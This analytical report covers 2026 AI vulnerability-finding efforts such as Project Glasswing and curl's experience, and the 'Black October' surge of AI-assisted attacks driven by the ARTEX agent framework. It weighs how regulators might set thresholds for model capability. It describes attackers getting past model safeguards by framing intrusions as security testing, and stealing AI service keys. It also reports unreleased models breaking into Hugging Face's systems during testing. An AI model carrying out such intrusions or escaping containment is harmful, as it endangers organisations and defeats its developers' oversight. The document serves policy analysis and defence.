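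Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had missed some unannounced fixes. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

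A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the position on 2 November, for flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 | |
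| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 12% of reports |

The largest backlog builds up before flaws are reported to maintainers. About 28,000 candidate flaws had not gone to an outside firm or directly to a maintainer. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Another 4,000 or so findings had passed review but had not led to a report. Some of these duplicate known flaws, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

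The second backlog consists of about 4,500 reports that had not yet led to a patch. Many were too recent to expect one. Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report, grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November. But even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws on the September list, they would have covered only 23 per cent of it.

The dashboard counts findings and shows where they queue, but it doesn't show how long each one has waited. A flaw in the middle of the first queue could have been there for a week or six months.

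### How the choice of denominator changes the verdict

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It compared the 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger with all 37,966 candidates. Other comparisons give very different figures.

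| Repairs | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 5,276 ledger entries, without duplicates and withdrawn findings | 4.1% |
| 629 patched, according to the dashboard | 5,087 reports to maintainers | 12.4% |

The first comparison shows how little of the AI's output has led to a recorded repair. It provides almost no evidence about maintainers, because they can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them and an unknown number of the candidates are not real flaws.

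The figure of 5,276 comes from Infosecurity Magazine (2026) and equals the 7,349 entries minus 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The magazine describes the remaining findings as validated, real and unique, but many went to maintainers without outside review, so some will turn out to be harmless or wrong.

The third comparison is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, and that only 217 of these 629 are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

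The trend also depends on which of the two counts one uses. VulnCheck reported that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since September, from 202 to 217. But VulnCheck had noted in its September review that the dashboard showed 421 patches, and by that measure maintainers had patched another 208 flaws in two months. Both increases are far smaller than the nearly 12,000 new candidates that Anthropic's models produced over the same period.

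VulnCheck's claims about the quality of the reports are better supported. Anthropic's rate of 94 per cent "true positives" applies only to the sixth of findings that outside firms reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. Some maintainers must have spent time working out that two reports described the same bug.

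The models also overrate how serious flaws are. In May, outside reviewers (and in a few cases Anthropic staff) checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 per cent as real but only 62 per cent as high or critical. KIberblick repeats a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. A volunteer who sorts reports by the model's rating will therefore review quite a few less urgent ones first.

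VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 registered vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. The number is hard to interpret, because a flaw that maintainers repair before attackers learn of it would also count as unexploited. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that the May update lacks detail and that outsiders have to take the company's word for its results. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but this leaves the largest claims unchecked.

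### Repairs that the ledger leaves out

The ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic wrote in May that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The partners have not published a combined count of fixes, so even the third percentage in the table could be far from Glasswing's overall success rate.

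Companies appear to repair their own code faster than open-source projects do. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies owning the code they fix. They can assign staff to it, whereas an outsider's report to an open-source project has to wait for a volunteer.

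More careful reports may help too. KIberblick runs a small AI bug-finding project that checks every finding and attaches proof before contacting a maintainer. By its own count, 80 per cent of its 120 findings in 15 projects are now fixed, but the sample is tiny. The approach wouldn't remove Anthropic's first backlog, since someone would still have to check the findings.

### curl and the cost of reading reports

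In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans an open-source project and sends the results straight to its maintainers. By then, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company as being "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service moves much of that validation to the maintainers who sign up for it.

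curl signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. VulnCheck reported an early tally of 34, in which the project had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and left nine undecided. The final result for all 45 appears in Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by the project's lead developer.

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
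| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a suggested change that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but says they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. He adds that curl has recently become stricter about what qualifies. Most of the reports describe unlikely combinations of settings that no user is known to have tried. Some suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to read a very long report and write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

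An Anthropic researcher had earlier used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for years. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project brought its next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, after a report of one significant flaw. The project fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities at the same time.

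curl could respond quickly to one serious report, but the volume has worn its maintainers down. Since 26 October, they have required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help to assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users get the repair. Overload has therefore reduced protection in a small way, even though every accurate report helps the project.

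Maintainers can save some effort by changing the order in which they handle security findings. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes ranking findings by how people use the software as well as by severity, so that volunteers don't spend time on a serious flaw in code that nobody can reach.

### From release to installation

Anthropic's count of 629 patches covers fixes that maintainers have published, which users may not yet have installed. A company that runs hundreds of programs usually tests each update before installing it, and many open-source components are built into other products, whose makers have to issue their own updates.

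The best figures on this last stage come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. They cover flaws that the US government lists as already being exploited, which organisations have strong reason to fix first. Eclypsium, a security company, quotes the 2026 edition as finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), so organisations were falling behind before Glasswing and before AI added to the number of patches.

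These figures suggest that fixing a serious flaw takes roughly 57 days after its maintainer receives a report, with two weeks to write the patch and 43 days to install it. A typical organisation would have been safe by 28 August, when Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, only if the maintainer had heard of the flaw by about 2 July. The 4.7-month buffer was long enough for flaws that were handled without delay at every step. But Anthropic added 63 per cent of the entries in its November ledger after 8 September, and those flaws were fixed too late or have not been fixed. The estimate is also optimistic, because most organisations in Verizon's data never finished installing the patches.

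For open-source software, the main delays are in checking findings before they are reported and installing patches after they are released. Writing a patch takes less time if a maintainer is free to do it. A better model would speed up discovery, which is already the fastest stage, but it would help more if it could check its own findings reliably enough for people to trust them.

Some defences don't depend on finding each flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes an effort to reduce how much code attackers can reach. Claude examined 25 projects and found 493 places where software exposed more than it needed to. In 94 of them, a combination of settings silently switched off a security control. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, the maintainers moved a check so that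 strangers could no longer reach some experimental code. Their first attempt left two gaps, but with version 10.6, strangers can reach about a fifth less code before logging in. Any undiscovered flaws in that fifth are now harder to exploit on machines where administrators have installed the new version.

### Biological defences

Far fewer biological defences have been delivered, and much of the record is plans. One clear improvement is the updated DNA-screening software from the *Science* study, though it helps only if suppliers use it. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order.

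Governments have been slow to require screening. In April 2024, the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025, just as it was due to take effect, a new executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. The framework would not have applied to private buyers without federal funding. Britain issued guidance in 2024, but it is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but suppliers don't have to follow them unless they are adopted.

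Britain authorised its first covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic. But an outbreak that doubled every week would still grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days if nothing slowed it, and factories would then need more time to make enough doses.

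Much therefore depends on noticing an outbreak early and having protective equipment ready. The United States has had a national system for testing wastewater since 2020, but it mostly looks for pathogens that officials chose in advance. Only smaller programmes sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen. In early 2020, the American stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks that officials thought a full pandemic would require. A government that wanted to rely on masks would need to show how far that share had risen and how quickly it could deliver masks to hospital staff and other essential workers.

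Most of these facts date from 2025 or earlier, and governments may have made progress since. But to relax a limit on biological capabilities, a regulator would need evidence of defences in use, such as suppliers refusing repeated test orders, rather than a target for vaccines or a proposal for screening.

### Who pays for resilience

AI companies have put some money into repairing open-source software. The Atlantic Council reports $12.5 million in industry grants, from March 2026, to help maintainers sort and fix reported flaws. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers, on top of an earlier $4 million. SecurityWeek notes that the $35 million consists of credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for scanning, and perhaps for drafting patches, but not for a maintainer's salary, so the largest contribution adds most to scanning, the stage that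 already has the most capacity.

The US government, by contrast, has cut some of its funding for biological defence. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. The fastest covid vaccines used mRNA, but officials said they doubted its effectiveness against respiratory viruses and would favour other kinds of vaccine. The projects were worth about ten times as much as the three contributions to open-source security combined.

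Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments' neglect of resilience partly on the difficulty of getting many public and private bodies to act together. In AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they also argue that it is easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large.

Their explanation fits the installation figures quite well, since organisations were already fixing a smaller share of dangerous flaws before the new models arrived. It fits less well with the idea that governments will invest once they understand the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that governments that fail to invest in resilience will end up taking more burdensome and less effective measures against AI. A government too slow to get hospital computers patched this year would probably still be too slow next year, and in the meantime a limit on a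 few developers may be the only measure it can carry out.

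## Attacks recorded after advanced cyber capability became widely available

By September 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which turned known browser flaws into working attacks about as well as Mythos Preview had in April. Reports of AI-assisted attacks then rose so sharply that some security experts named the following month "Black October". The name covers newly disclosed flaws, attempted attacks, successful break-ins and harm, and their figures differ widely.

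Disclosed flaws are the easiest to count. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cites research by Google's threat analysts that found AI had doubled the monthly number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026. In October, Microsoft issued its largest update ever, which repaired more than 1,400 flaws. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited 5 to 6 per cent of flaws. If that share held, doubling the number of disclosures would also double the number of exploited flaws.

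### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70 per cent of websites. People had suggested as early as 2004 that an attack like October's might be possible, but according to the computer scientist Sundararajan, researchers could not make one work. In 2026, two teams succeeded using AI. Calif, an AI company, used OpenAI's models, while the security company Wiz used its own AI agent along with models from Google and OpenAI. They found two flaws, now known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a server.

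On 20 October, PHP's maintainers announced that an emergency patch was coming. Details of the attack leaked before the patch was ready, and OpenAI announced the discovery the same day, which spread the news far beyond security specialists. The maintainers released the patch on 21 October, but it did not cover older versions of PHP. The US National Security Agency urged site owners to install the patch immediately or take their sites offline.

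Attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws before the public announcement. Amazon recorded an attempt against one of its decoy servers on 17 October and doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Hindustan Times reports that Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts across its network in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total soon reached millions.

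Confirmed break-ins were far rarer. The security company Hacktron reviewed the public evidence at the end of the month. In the main confirmed campaign, an attacker took control of one internal server and 24 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a company's network. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Wiz had not seen any complete attack succeed on the systems it monitors.

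One attacker can send the same request to thousands of sites, and some victims may not know that an intruder got in, so dividing 24 by several million does not give a success rate. Even so, few attempts are likely to succeed, because the attack depends on how a server arranges its memory. That arrangement varies with the version of PHP and the software running on the server, so an attack built for one server rarely works on another. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models adapted the attack to a new target within hours, but the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

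Defenders responded quickly by their usual standards. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines fell by about 67 per cent in the first week, and that just over half of the affected organisations had no vulnerable machines left. In Verizon's data for 2025, the median time to fix a flaw under attack was 43 days. The samples differ, but the publicity that attracted attackers probably also made companies patch faster. Products with PHP hidden inside them were harder to fix. By 28 October, the Dutch cybersecurity agency was tracking 757 products, of which it listed 144 as fixed, 218 as vulnerable and 354 as still under investigation.

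### Other attacks that autumn

The other flaws disclosed that month had very different outcomes. Plex, which makes software for home media servers, had released a fix for its flaws in early August, and a researcher described them publicly on 16 October. About a day later, attackers began exploiting them to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on machines whose owners had not updated. When a researcher reported weak keys at eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, Google blocked the keys in its Chrome browser within two hours, and nobody has reported any misuse of them.

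Alpine Linux, an operating-system project, tried twice to patch a flaw in GitLab, the software that stores its code, and failed both times. It first installed the wrong version by mistake. After attackers targeted it on 20 and 21 October, it upgraded again, but its copy of GitLab used a standard component that lacked the repair. The project found no evidence of a break-in but rebuilt the system because it couldn't rule one out.

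Many of the autumn's attacks used ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through a break-in, from scanning the target to stealing data. Its author published it in July as a tool for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it. ARTEX contains no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to the summary in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

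| Campaign | Attempted | Confirmed compromises | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Millions of attempts on Cloudflare's network | 24 firewalls and one server | No public figure |
| Customers of ConnectWise's backup service | More than 2,250 customer systems | At least 162 | No public figure |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations | At least 9 | No public figure |
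| Three South Korean banks | No public count | No public count | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean criminal gang | More than 90 organisations | No public count | About 8.2 million records stolen |

All the campaigns below the first row involved ARTEX. The second column is easy to mistake for the third. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says the ConnectWise attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* explains that this figure counts attempted sign-ins. On the confirmed figures, about 7 per cent succeeded. The numbers for Vapor Panda are less certain, because The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives about 140 breaches instead of nine.

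### National figures

Japan has published the most detailed official count. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to a government commission. According to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month until June, then 212 in July, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about ten in September to about 52 in October.

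The number of separate attacks probably rose less than that. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, and each may have to file a report. A Japanese research institute that counts incidents differently found 193 in all of October, 2.4 times the September total. The commission's figures also leave out banks and telecoms companies, and its data can't show how many of the attackers used AI.

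The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* reports that a ransomware attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier in early October cut off services for 495 companies and local governments. One of them, a frozen-food distributor, had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners. The total of 260 million leaked records is a less clear measure of harm. It is more than twice Japan's population, so it counts people more than once, and it doesn't show how many of them lost money.

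On 24 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but they gave no figure. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the officials believed none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency's last annual figures, 1,831 reported attacks and 80 nationally significant incidents, stop at the end of August, so they will be a useful baseline for the next set.

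The FBI was similarly vague on 5 December, when it warned of automated campaigns against critical infrastructure, governments and police forces since at least October. Its notice lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) observes that the notice does not count the incidents or estimate losses. A day earlier, the *New York Times* reported that American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to breach an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Department of Agriculture. *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* (Hindustan Times) notes that the agencies have not confirmed the link and that China denies it.

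AI hacking ability may have caused some of the disruption even where nobody attacked, because defenders were responding to it. Officials attributed most of the outages that hit American agencies and Microsoft services in November to technical faults. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of them.

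### What caused the rise

The best evidence about which models attackers used comes from ARTEX installations they controlled. The FBI found that most of these installations used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. It attributed this to the models' balance of capability and cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. The NCSC also blamed "cheap, capable open models", along with illegal resellers of access to other models. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the attacker gave the AI only basic instructions and it found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

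This evidence supports blaming open-weight models in general, but not GLM-5.3 in particular. GLM-5.3's release in late August fits the timing of the British rise, but so does ARTEX's release in July, and the FBI named a different family of models as the attackers' favourite. It is also unclear whether the attackers needed the weights. ARTEX connects to outside providers, so many attackers may have been renting DeepSeek's models. Open weights still matter because another provider could offer the same model if one cut these attackers off.

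Illicit access to closed models also contributed. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys to commercial AI services, then using them to pay for further thefts. The attacker who hit the South Korean banks combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic says it disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Attackers who wanted to adapt the PHP attack quickly had good reason to seek closed models, since the open ones failed in Hacktron's tests. The researchers who uncovered the firewall campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

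Better detection probably explains some of the increase. ARTEX is noisy on a network and sometimes leaves its name in the records, so investigators can identify its attacks more easily than those of a quieter tool. But detection seems unlikely to explain a fivefold jump in Japan's daily reports within weeks. The commission first released these statistics after the jump, so their publication can't have prompted companies to file more reports.

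Disclosure by defenders clearly drove the surge against PHP. Attempts multiplied within minutes of the announcement, and Plex's users were fairly safe until a researcher explained how to attack them. But Japan's count, the most striking official figure, ended on 16 October, before PHP's announcement and the first known PHP attack, so the most famous flaws of Black October did not contribute to it. The attacks the NCSC described relied on leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, and attackers can exploit these without an announcement.

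Conditions inside each country matter too. TRT Haber, citing the *Financial Times*, reports an analyst's finding that Japan had about half as many reported incidents as the United States from January to September, but 43 per cent more in October. Attackers everywhere could get the same models, so a change that large must be partly due to which targets they chose, how well those targets were defended or how the targets reported incidents. Nobody has published the data needed to measure precisely how much each cause contributed. Most plausibly, cheap models and a free attack program made neglected systems worth attacking, while disclosure caused the sudden rush of attacks on PHP.

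### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

A few weeks before the worst of October's news, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had since matched Mythos, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence of much change. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger. He criticized, among others, the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

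On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous, and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, and thought people are good at muddling through.

The autumn's events support him on one point, because banks, power grids and hospitals did not collapse together, and most of the known damage was stolen data and local disruption. But the release of GLM-5.3 is a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected companies had been using Mythos Preview to look for flaws for 4.7 months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds. An April release would have given attackers Mythos before any of that work was done.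 Five or six weeks was also too short a test, since attackers need time to adopt a model and victims need time to notice an attack.

DeepSeek's cheaper models were popular with criminals. If criminals could do so much with these weaker models, an open Mythos might have added less danger than people feared. But it also means that the danger existed before GLM-5.3, so calm after that model's release would have been weak evidence of safety.

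The NCSC's leaders blame the same events on poor defences. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, points to weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long", and says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that they got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. His agency believes that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. If so, the remedies already exist, but many organisations have not applied them despite having had years to do so, and a regulator should therefore plan around the defences that are in place.

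Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the undergrowth. Lambert's view is similar, but Joyce puts more weight on the damage. But OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer thinks that defenders can patch every bug, and he wants a different model of defence. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, thought that companies would have to hold on for about 18 months, and urged them to ask their boards for help with "the basics".

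Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason for tolerating open models. It accepts that criminals will use them to do billions of dollars of damage, but argues that society can see this kind of harm coming and respond, whereas a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was too late. The argument works for gradual, repairable harms, but is weak for harms such as a hospital losing its records in the first wave of attacks.

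### What each threshold would have caught

An absolute threshold that covered GLM-5.3 would probably have missed the DeepSeek Flash models, which attackers preferred partly because they were cheap. A threshold low enough to cover those models would also apply to many ordinary ones, and would still miss ARTEX, which is an attack program rather than a model. A regulator could test each model with the best attack program available, but would have had to repeat the tests when ARTEX appeared in July.

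Absolute limits look more useful for difficult attacks. The PHP case suggests that in October some dangerous work still required a frontier model, so controls on access could still make a difference. Frontier models have since advanced. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had, in every completed run, broken into a simulated company network with strong security and no planted route in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's caution that this doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. A fixed limit at that level would cover an ability that open models are not known to have.

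A threshold tied to the frontier would have exempted most of the models that attackers used, because they were older or weaker than the best models. It would have covered the models that could adapt the PHP attack. Such a threshold is therefore a reasonable rule for new dangers but a bad one for common crime.

An availability test would have allowed risk creep as one cheap model followed another. The stolen keys also raise the problem of deciding what counts as available. A company might treat a closed model as restricted even though criminals were buying access to it from resellers. But if the test counted that access, the theft would become a reason to release the model more widely.

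A threshold based on current defences would have tracked events most closely. Japan's reports rose every month from July, which might have prompted a regulator to tighten its limits before October. Lawfare suggested that governments wait and gather similar evidence, including how many flaws each new model uncovers, whether software makers repair them and what open models can do. But the October figures appeared only at the end of the month, two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so a stricter limit at that point could have stopped only the next release.

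### Harm before release and the missing record for biology

If applied only at public release, none of these tests would have stopped the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The adaptation buffer gave Hugging Face no protection because the attack did not depend on criminals obtaining the models. To prevent such harm, a threshold has to apply during training and testing, and the developer has to contain the model as well as control customers' use of it.

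Biology has no comparable record of incidents. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says there has been no major biological or chemical incident involving AI so far, though he mentions an attack in India in which models were consulted about poisons such as ricin. For software, Cloudflare could count attempts by the hour and Wiz could see within a week how many machines remained exposed, but no one appears to publish similar figures for attempts to make biological weapons. A regulator can't tell from the lack of a major attack alone whether models give too little help, existing barriers work, or very few people have tried.
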